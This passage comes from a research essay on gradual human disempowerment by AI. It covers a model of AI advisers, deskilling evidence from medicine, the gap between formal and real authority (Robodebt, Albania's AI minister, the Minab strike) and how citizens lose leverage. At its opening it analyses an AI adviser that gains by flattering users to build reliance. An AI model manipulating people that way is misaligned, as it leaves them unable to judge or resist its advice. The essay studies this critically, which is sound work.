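A safety check at launch would miss all of this, because at launch the person ignores the adviser. Shortening the relationship works better. With slower reliance-building (*η* = 0.01) and a patience of 0.95, flattery is never worthwhile if the system wipes the accumulated reliance every 15 rounds, but it is if the wipe comes every 16. The problem remains even with a kind adviser, because at a reliance of 0.89 a person can guarantee his or her own choice in only 11 per cent of rounds. No harm results while the adviser recommends what the person wants, but the person could not resist if the advice changed.

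The model treats the person as passive. Reliance depends on the adviser's messages and never on whether the advice turned out well, whereas a real user who loses money on a tip may stop listening. The modeled person also can't use advice to inform their own plan. So the theorem shows that an incentive to build reliance can exist, but doesn't estimate how strong it is in any product. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied bear on one assumption, that building reliance lowers approval at first. If users like reliance-building messages straight away, *c* is zero, the threshold falls to zero, and even an impatient adviser gains by sending them. But users who want reassurance may just rate more generously in general.

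Oberman also leaves out any loss of skill. Whenever the person in the model ignores the adviser, they do the task as well as ever.

### When doctors work without the AI

Medicine has the best evidence on whether people do worse alone after working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

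The drop is large, but the study wasn't randomised. If the doctors tended to use the software for patients likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and notes that it doesn't show a lasting loss.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

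| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which looks a lot like chance.

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to the software may watch the screen less closely when the software is off, but recover once it is removed permanently. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses that could hide a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the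 trial, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

A lapse of attention that ends when people go back to doing the work themselves would harm self-government much less than a lost ability would. People who learned with AI from the start might be at greater risk, but the little evidence on them is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with and without detection software and reported that it improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. However, their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

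### Accepting wrong answers

People also need judgment to catch an AI's mistakes while it is running, and the experiments on this are more worrying. Dratsch and colleagues, whose work Sánchez also reviews, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because real systems err much less often and no patient's health depended on the answers.

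An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Training didn't reliably protect doctors either. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Those whose chatbot gave wrong advice on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

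None of this is unique to machines. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. People also don't accept everything a computer suggests. Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, by now an old model, while they worked through difficult cases. Those doctors scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Nobody measured why the doctors who had access to it didn't do better, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

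The radiologists followed bad advice and Goh's doctors gained little from good advice, so both groups may have had trouble telling good advice from bad. Sánchez suggests that this depends on how hard the advice is to check. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on a screen in seconds, but checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and most government decisions are more like the diagnosis.

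Reliance on AI often improves results. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. A hospital that stopped using AI support to preserve its radiologists' skills would miss cancers. Any decline in judgment is therefore likely to happen in organisations whose results are improving, where few people will look for it.

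### Losing a skill and losing power

People often lose skills without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so still knows where they are and can go where they like. According to the researchers, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment. People can also lose some influence without losing any skill. The person whose chatbot misstated their view of the forest, for example, still knows how to write a letter.

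Sailors who use satellite navigation can safely forget how to navigate by the stars, partly because they will notice a faulty receiver when the coastline isn't where it should be, and because engineers can repair the system. The same conditions suggest a test for government. A people can safely lose a skill if they can still notice when the system that replaced it fails, and if someone can still repair or replace that system.

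By this test, citizens need to notice that hospital queues have grown, find out which decision caused this, and know what they would rather have, but they don't need to know how to draft a budget. Someone who asks the same chatbot what the government did and whether it was right has no independent way to check either answer. Officials must also be able to think of options that the system didn't offer, and to keep a service running while they replace the system. Nobody knows how few people with these skills a society can safely rely on, but it can leave them to a fairly small number of specialists, as it does with bridge-building, provided other people can find those specialists and have reason to trust them.

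Even skilled people can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't noticed because, as Sánchez explains, they see alerts one patient at a time. Finding the fault took statisticians, records and permission to publish. An organisation can lose that kind of judgment by closing an audit office, even if its doctors are as skilled as before.

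### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists have recently had to decide what they still want to understand themselves. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) receives papers written with AI's help. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

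STOC therefore requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper for its 2027 meeting. The *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties in a way that reflects the authors' own understanding. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

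STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors hand the work to AI if they disclose any substantial use, but it requires both a correct proof and a person who understands it. Similarly, an official can approve a correct AI-drafted document without understanding it.

Enforcement may be weak. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, which would mean 400 to 800 hours of video, and reviewers don't have to watch any of it. Reviewers can't ask questions during a recording, so an author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and authors won't learn which papers it has accepted until February 2027.

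### From individuals to whole societies

These findings fall far short of showing that a public could become unable to take back decisions it has handed to AI. Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations with one company's chatbot, and the doctors were mostly looking for abnormalities in images. None of these researchers tested whether voters or officials had become less able to govern.

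How individual errors add up depends on whether people make the same ones. Suppose three radiologists vote on a mammogram and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose all three see the same wrong suggestion and, like the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment, are each right only 20 per cent of the time. The majority will then be right about 10 per cent of the time. Individual failures therefore don't imply that a society will fail, but having many people decide doesn't necessarily protect it. A second opinion, a free press or an election can correct scattered mistakes, but they work badly when everyone has consulted the same system.

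A society can also lose a skill that no individual has lost, if experienced officials retire and nobody has trained successors. Studies that compare the same doctors before and after they start using AI can't detect this kind of loss. Safeguards are also harder to apply to a whole society than to one person. Oberman finds that an outside limit on reliance would protect a person's ability to decide, but points out that the people who set and enforce such limits use AI too.

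Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual effects could spread. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but produce results that match human values less well, they could displace people working alone, and more of the economy and culture would drift from what people want. Nobody has tested this. Sharma and colleagues also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without much distortion of anyone's beliefs, values or actions. Citizens could see what was going wrong and agree on what they wanted instead, but find that no institution needed to listen to them.

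## Who decides when a person signs off on an AI's work

Part of the second premise is that people can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while losing real authority, control over what gets decided. An example is the mayor who signs whatever an AI system drafts. If that can happen, a law that requires a human signature protects less than it seems to.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in companies long before it arose with AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority) and models how different people can hold them. In the model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. Both investigate, and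 the boss has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, while the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed boss chooses the project that suits the boss best. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a favourite, and the boss accepts because it will probably turn out better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore in effect makes the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss could refuse.

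Suppose the boss is an official choosing a flood defence, and an AI system replaces the human assistant as adviser. In this invented example, the right choice is worth 1 to the official. The adviser's preferred option is the right choice 90 per cent of the time and worth nothing otherwise.

| | Human assistant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Official learns enough to choose (*E*) | 60% | 10% |
| Adviser learns enough to choose (*e*) | 50% | 95% |
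| Official's own choice prevails | 60% | 10% |
| Adviser's choice prevails | 20% | 85.5% |
| Nobody knows enough, so nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Average value to the official | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The official has the same right to overrule the adviser in both columns. But with the AI system, the official actually makes only one decision in ten, and gets better results.

The model also explains why the official would stop investigating. Investigating helps only when the adviser has found nothing or has proposed the wrong project, so its value is 1 − 0.9*e*. This value falls from 0.55 with the assistant to about 0.15 with the AI system. An official with other work to do will sensibly investigate less often as the adviser gets better.

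Aghion and Tirole don't treat this as a fault. In their model, a boss may even want to be too busy to check, because subordinates work harder on proposals they expect to be approved. That reason doesn't apply to software, which needs no such encouragement. The boss can also take back control at any time by investigating more, but an official who no longer knows how to assess a flood defence can't.

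### From the evidence to the default

Real authority usually shifts from a person to an AI in small steps. For example, a county engineer might be able to afford repairs to five of the county's 40 bridges. An AI system could start by summarising the inspection reports for her. If a summary omits a cracked bearing, the crack can't affect her choice unless she reads the original report or visits the bridge.

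Next, the system ranks the bridges. There are 658,008 ways to choose five bridges from 40, so she considers only the top eight, which leaves 56 combinations. Suppose the ranking accounts for traffic but not for how long the detour would be if a bridge closed. She will then never consider a bridge that serves one remote village, although nobody decided to neglect the village.

The system then drafts the repair order and the reasons for it. She can accept the draft by signing it, but if she wants to swap one bridge for another, she has to rewrite the reasons and defend the change. If her choice turns out badly, people will ask why she overruled the system, whereas if the system's choice turns out badly, she will have followed the usual procedure. Finally, to save time, the county lets each order take effect after five days unless she objects, so repairs go ahead even if she is on holiday.

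She can refuse the order at every stage, but each one makes refusal rarer and less well informed. By the end someone else, not necessarily the AI, has settled nearly everything. If the county's finance director chose the ranking's weights, much of the real authority lies there, but it lies with the supplier if the supplier chose them and nobody at the county knows what they are.

Human staff also summarise, rank and draft, and politicians have complained for generations that civil servants run the government. But an engineer with several human advisers can check their advice against each other's, because an adviser who wanted a different bridge has a reason to mention a cracked bearing that another left out. She loses that protection when one AI system does all the summarising, ranking and drafting.

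### Limits that the supplier sets

An organisation that buys an AI adviser can write its own instructions for it, but the supplier has already trained it to favour some kinds of answer. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this arrangement. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce, given its supplier's training. Instructions can change the advice within that range but can't widen it.

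Park measures the range with a budget, *κ*, for how far the system's behaviour can move from its starting point. Suppose that, when asked neutrally, a system recommends option B with probability *p*, which is more than a half. To make it favour option A instead, the budget must be at least

*κ* = −½ × ln(4*p*(1 − *p*))

This is about 0.51 if *p* is 0.90, 1.61 if *p* is 0.99 and 2.76 if *p* is 0.999. So the more firmly training has settled an answer, the harder it is for the buyer to change it.

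To test this, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can carry on and monitor it (A) or halt production to find the source (B). In every dilemma, B matched the aims that AI companies publish, such as safety and honesty. Park asked each question 50 times neutrally and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure towards A, such as a warning that the company would probably go bankrupt within months. The table includes reversals only for dilemmas where the model did not favour A at the start.

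| Model | Dilemmas where it didn't favour A at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before such training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after such training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The choice of supplier made a large difference on some subjects. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed its advice in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent. Neither reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty. In another test, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups with a stake in a company's decision. Training left the rankings about as lopsided as before, but it cut the share that put shareholders first from 69 to 28 per cent and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 per cent.

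Park's experiment included no human decision-makers, so it shows that suppliers limit the advice managers get, but not that managers follow it. Its models were small, and newer ones may behave differently. The untrained Llama chose B 49 per cent of the time on average, so some of its flexibility may have been random answering. The rigidity may also be welcome. Bankruptcy is a poor reason to ignore rising contamination in food, and the public might be glad of an adviser that doesn't change its advice under financial pressure. But a buyer who agrees with the supplier's values now has no say in whether a later update changes them.

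Park also suggests that organisations may prefer to hand over the decisions they find most divisive, because using an AI system's answer lets them avoid an internal fight. If so, they would lose practice at settling those disputes. Settling such disputes is much of a parliament's job. Park offers no evidence that this is happening.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A signature still protects people if the person signing can spot a bad decision. Radiologists often missed the errors when AI gave them wrong suggestions, and earlier research on government found similar problems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On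 average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. As with the sepsis alerts, this pattern is hard to see in any single case.

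Some reviewers do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had corrupted some of the risk scores that staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with other information they had about the families.

Even a fairly good reviewer can make results worse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims a week and gets 2 per cent wrong, which is 200 errors. Its reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, so 120 remain. They also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 errors and brings the total to 218. A manager who saw these figures would tell the reviewers to interfere less, and in an ordinary week that would be right. It would do harm in a week when the system failed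 badly, because the reviewers would have learned to leave it alone.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI in today's sense. It took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming.

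Staff used to investigate such mismatches before claiming money back. Under Robodebt, people had to prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips several years old. If they didn't, the averaged figure generally stood and they owed the money. Making that figure the default took most of the real authority over debts away from staff.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Ministers and senior officials held both formal and real authority over it, since people in government chose the averaging method and kept it despite legal warnings. Frontline staff lost the most control. Members of an appeals tribunal could overturn individual debts, and from 2017 some ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, so other people kept receiving the same letter.

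Under Robodebt, real authority moved upwards from many officials to a few, not to a machine. Australians also took that authority back. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that one such debt was unlawful, and it later refunded or cancelled hundreds of thousands of others. The correction relied on courts that didn't use the department's software and on lawyers who could explain what was wrong with the calculations.

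### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania seemed to go further than any other country in handing decisions to AI when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would be minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess each bid for government contracts independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". That would have given an AI system real authority over a lot of public money.

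It hasn't happened so far. In a later speech, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that work on the new electronic procurement system was about to start and that Diella was still in preparation. In summarizing the plan, the government says that technology will support every stage and people will continue to make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

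IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for kickbacks. The investigation continues, and Diella's development isn't among the suspect contracts. As of August 2026, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

Diella therefore has a minister's title but no real authority, and human officials still have the formal authority to award contracts. Real authority could shift without another announcement. Rama's plan would have Diella oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. A specification can rule out every supplier but one before any official chooses a winner. If the plan goes ahead, much of the real authority would pass to whoever configures the system. Prosecutors are already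 investigating the agency that built it.

### Rules that AI drafts

Governments have also begun to use AI to write rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to have AI draft new laws and suggest changes to existing ones, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, and the department's top lawyer told them that rules need only be good enough.

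Formal authority doesn't change in either case. The Emirati leadership still approves the laws, and American officials still sign the regulations. Who holds real authority depends on what the instructions leave open. An official might ask a model for a rule that makes operators inspect pipelines "regularly". The draft has to specify how often, which pipelines are exempt and what counts as an inspection. If the official had no view on these points and nobody revisits them, the model has decided them.

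People outside the department can also check American regulations. Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, and companies or campaigners can challenge the final version in court. A pipeline operator with its own engineers will read the exemptions closely, so someone will probably notice a bad clause, but the operator has no reason to complain about one that is too lenient.

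### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir, combines intelligence and helps American commanders select targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children.

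One desk approving 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have had 86 seconds per target, while fifty desks splitting the work would have had 72 minutes per target. The public doesn't know how many people reviewed the targets, or how many targets planners had approved before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the review was a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check what they are striking.

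Press accounts that cite American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the Pentagon's internal review reportedly also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

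Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to the military's outdated record of the site. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. Both accounts could be true, since software that relies on an outdated record will repeat its mistakes. A human analyst using the same record might have made the same error. In 1988, the crew of an American warship, without any AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

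David Petraeus, the retired general in EconoTimes' headline, believes that a human made the final decision. If so, that person held formal authority over the strike, but had real authority only with enough time and recent enough information about the site to say no. Otherwise, real authority lay partly with the people who maintained the record, the software that turned it into a recommendation, and the commanders who set the pace and could have chosen a slower one.

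Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the result of a decision matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. A check can't save the people in a building that has already been hit, but it can correct the record before the next strike. If the reports are right, the cuts to civilian-harm staff removed some of the people who would have done these checks. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts more emphasis on the decision itself, arguing that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

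### When citizens sign

Citizens also sign proposals that others have written. In some countries, people can propose a law and force a referendum on it by collecting enough signatures. Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI will make such initiatives cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft the law, find likely supporters and tailor the arguments to each one.

Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where unidentified backers pay for an AI system that detects public anxiety about immigration. It drafts an initiative for mass deportations and runs a signature drive that takes days instead of years. Invented personas then argue for the measure in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Although the citizens hold formal authority throughout, the backers hold much of the real authority because they choose the question and control most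 of what voters hear about it.

The signature requirement would also stop screening out proposals with little support. Suppose a country of 5 million voters requires 100,000 signatures. If campaigners can reach only one voter in ten, they need about 20 per cent of those they reach to sign. If AI lets them find every supporter, they need the support of only 2 per cent of the electorate. A country could raise the requirement, but that would shut out groups that campaign without AI.

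Altman's scenario is fiction, and his real examples are much weaker. A fabricated recording of a candidate circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody has shown that it changed the result. Wealthy groups have paid lawyers and signature collectors for decades, and cheap drafting could help people who could never afford either. Above all, 58 per cent of the voters in the story voted yes. Anyone who claims they didn't really decide has to show that they would have voted differently after hearing a fair debate, which Altman only assumes.

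### Kings who still sign

Constitutional monarchs have formal authority but little real authority. British bills still need the king's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Jan Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in His Majesty's name. Early kings had a large say in taxes and spending, but the present king has almost none. Kulveit expects that people could likewise remain nominally in charge of institutions that AI systems run.

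A critic replied that kings lost their power through force or the threat of it. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted limits on the crown. After the French executed Louis XVI, other monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. On this view, the real parallel would be AI systems seizing a few countries by force and the others surrendering, which is a takeover rather than a gradual handover.

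The critic is right about how the change began, but much of it came later and without a war. George I stopped regularly attending his ministers' meetings around 1717, and they grew used to settling business without him. In 1834, William IV dismissed a government, but the replacement he wanted couldn't control Parliament. Kings came to depend on ministers who had the information and could get taxes approved, much as Aghion and Tirole's boss depends on the subordinate. But the memory of force helped sustain these arrangements, so the case can't show that dependence alone would have been enough. It does show that formal and real authority can be held by different people for centuries while the formal roles survive.

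In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) predicts that elections and formal authority would survive while people's capacity to contest AI decisions declined beyond recovery. This would happen within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These estimates come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about how institutions decay.

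Officials can also use powers that had seemed merely formal. In 1975 Australia's governor-general, the queen's representative, dismissed the elected prime minister, Gough Whitlam, using a power that many Australians had thought was purely ceremonial. The dismissal succeeded because another politician was ready to form a government and the civil service carried on under him. An official who rejects an AI system's decisions would likewise need a workable alternative and people willing and able to carry it out.

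## Why institutions serve people they depend on

Gough Whitlam's dismissal succeeded partly because civil servants worked for his successor the next day. If they had all refused, the governor-general's signature would have achieved very little. Governments, armies and companies need people to do their work, pay their taxes and carry out their orders, and that need gives people leverage. The rest of the second premise is that people would lose this leverage if AI could do those things instead.

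### Deliberate control and the need for people

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate, explicit control, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and turning down jobs in industries they dislike. They also exert implicit control without meaning to, because institutions can't run without people's work and thought.

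Farmers, hauliers and baristas, for example, supply coffee mostly for their own gain, and none of them has to care about the person who drinks it. They profit because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and by one long-running measure labour has received around 60 per cent of national output for over a century.

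Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit control the more important of the two, and think people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. If institutions needed less human work and thought, both kinds of control would weaken. A strike doesn't threaten an employer whose workers are AI systems, and a company loses little revenue when people with little money boycott it. AI systems would also pursue the harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as keeping people hooked on a video feed, more effectively than human staff do. Losses of influence in one part of society would spread to others until people could no longer affect outcomes or command resources, and perhaps could no longer feed themselves.

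A people could lose leverage over its government without losing any rights. Suppose residents' taxes supply 90 of the 100 units in a government's budget. The residents demand a reform that would cost the rulers 20, and half of them threaten to stop paying taxes. Refusing would cost the rulers 45, so they give in. If taxes on AI companies later supply 80 of the 100 units, refusing would cost the rulers only 10, and they can ignore the threat. The threat stops working once the residents' contribution falls below 40, but they would notice no difference as it fell from 90 to 41. The example assumes that rulers care only about money. Elected rulers also want votes, and all rulers need people to carry out their orders.

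### Soldiers, officials and ideas

Governments rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and have families among the people they police. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power couldn't get their forces to storm the Russian parliament, and their coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and used other units. A government with automated forces wouldn't need to find willing units. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let states predict and stop unrest before it puts pressure on them.

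Officials soften the law in smaller ways, such as when a police officer lets someone off with a warning. An AI system could apply the same law with perfect consistency. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI to understand their own legal position.

People have leverage over culture because ideas need people to spread them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems can create and spread ideas without human followers, so this limit might disappear. There is only slight evidence of this so far. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their accounts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues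 say Sydney has done little actual harm.

### Losing influence and losing a living

People could lose influence while living well, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would also struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking share of what the economy produces | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
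| Culture | Human art and customs flourish but have little influence | People can't understand the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats citizens as an obstacle, under laws they can't follow |

Suppose people direct all spending at first, and total output then grows by 10 per cent a year while their incomes grow by 3 per cent. After 30 years their incomes are 2.4 times as high, but they direct only 14 per cent of spending. Ordinary statistics would show a long boom. Kulveit and colleagues see a cultural parallel in many Indigenous peoples of North America, who can now make more elaborate traditional art and share knowledge of their culture more widely, but remain culturally marginal in the states that govern them.

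Relative disempowerment would be enough for the argument about self-government, because a people can live comfortably without deciding anything. Absolute disempowerment requires more assumptions, including that AI-run activity bids up the prices of necessities and nobody stops it.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. States can correct markets through regulation, and public opinion can restrain states, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

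In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that people who kept their wealth would probably keep their cultural influence and their hold on the state too. Davidson later asked why systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another that way. The links between the economy, culture and the state don't by themselves determine whether these systems keep serving people. AI might turn them away from people by reducing the need for people in all three at once, because whichever system had to correct the others would be weakening too. But this requires AI to spread through all three at a similar pace. A state that still relied on human officials and soldiers could correct an automated economy.

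A remedy can also weaken people's check on the state. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. The residents in the earlier example would have nothing left to withhold, and the government could threaten to stop their payments. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in asking the state to protect people from harmful AI-made culture, because that would give officials power over what citizens hear.

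### When rulers needed people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes and military service. Britain, for example, extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of the First World War, which it couldn't have fought without them.

But rulers who need people may also coerce them. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, landlords were short of workers. English landlords tried to cap wages by law, but wages rose anyway and serfdom faded. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for their way of life and gave them no say in it. Governments can also use schools to control people. In *Education or Indoctrination?*,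 Agustina Paglayan (2022) argues that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. An institution's need for people therefore gives them leverage only if they can withhold what it needs.

People can also have influence without anyone needing their work. Most pensioners don't have jobs or serve in armies, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote, they own property, and younger people expect to grow old. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' rights depend on courts, police and taxpayers, which are all still made up of people the state needs. No country has yet had a population it didn't need, so we can't tell from history what would happen to one.

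### What oil does to governments

The nearest available test comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on their people. In theory, their governments can buy support and pay for police without bargaining with taxpayers.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after Ross allowed for income and several other differences, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar effect, while farm exports did not. Ross found at least some support for three explanations: governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, they can spend more on internal security, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of work and education that tend to encourage democracy.

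Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because an oil-rich dictatorship might have been a dictatorship even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of the tests countries became somewhat more democratic.

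Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, oil had given rulers much less independence from taxpayers. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder moves to democracy from about 1980.

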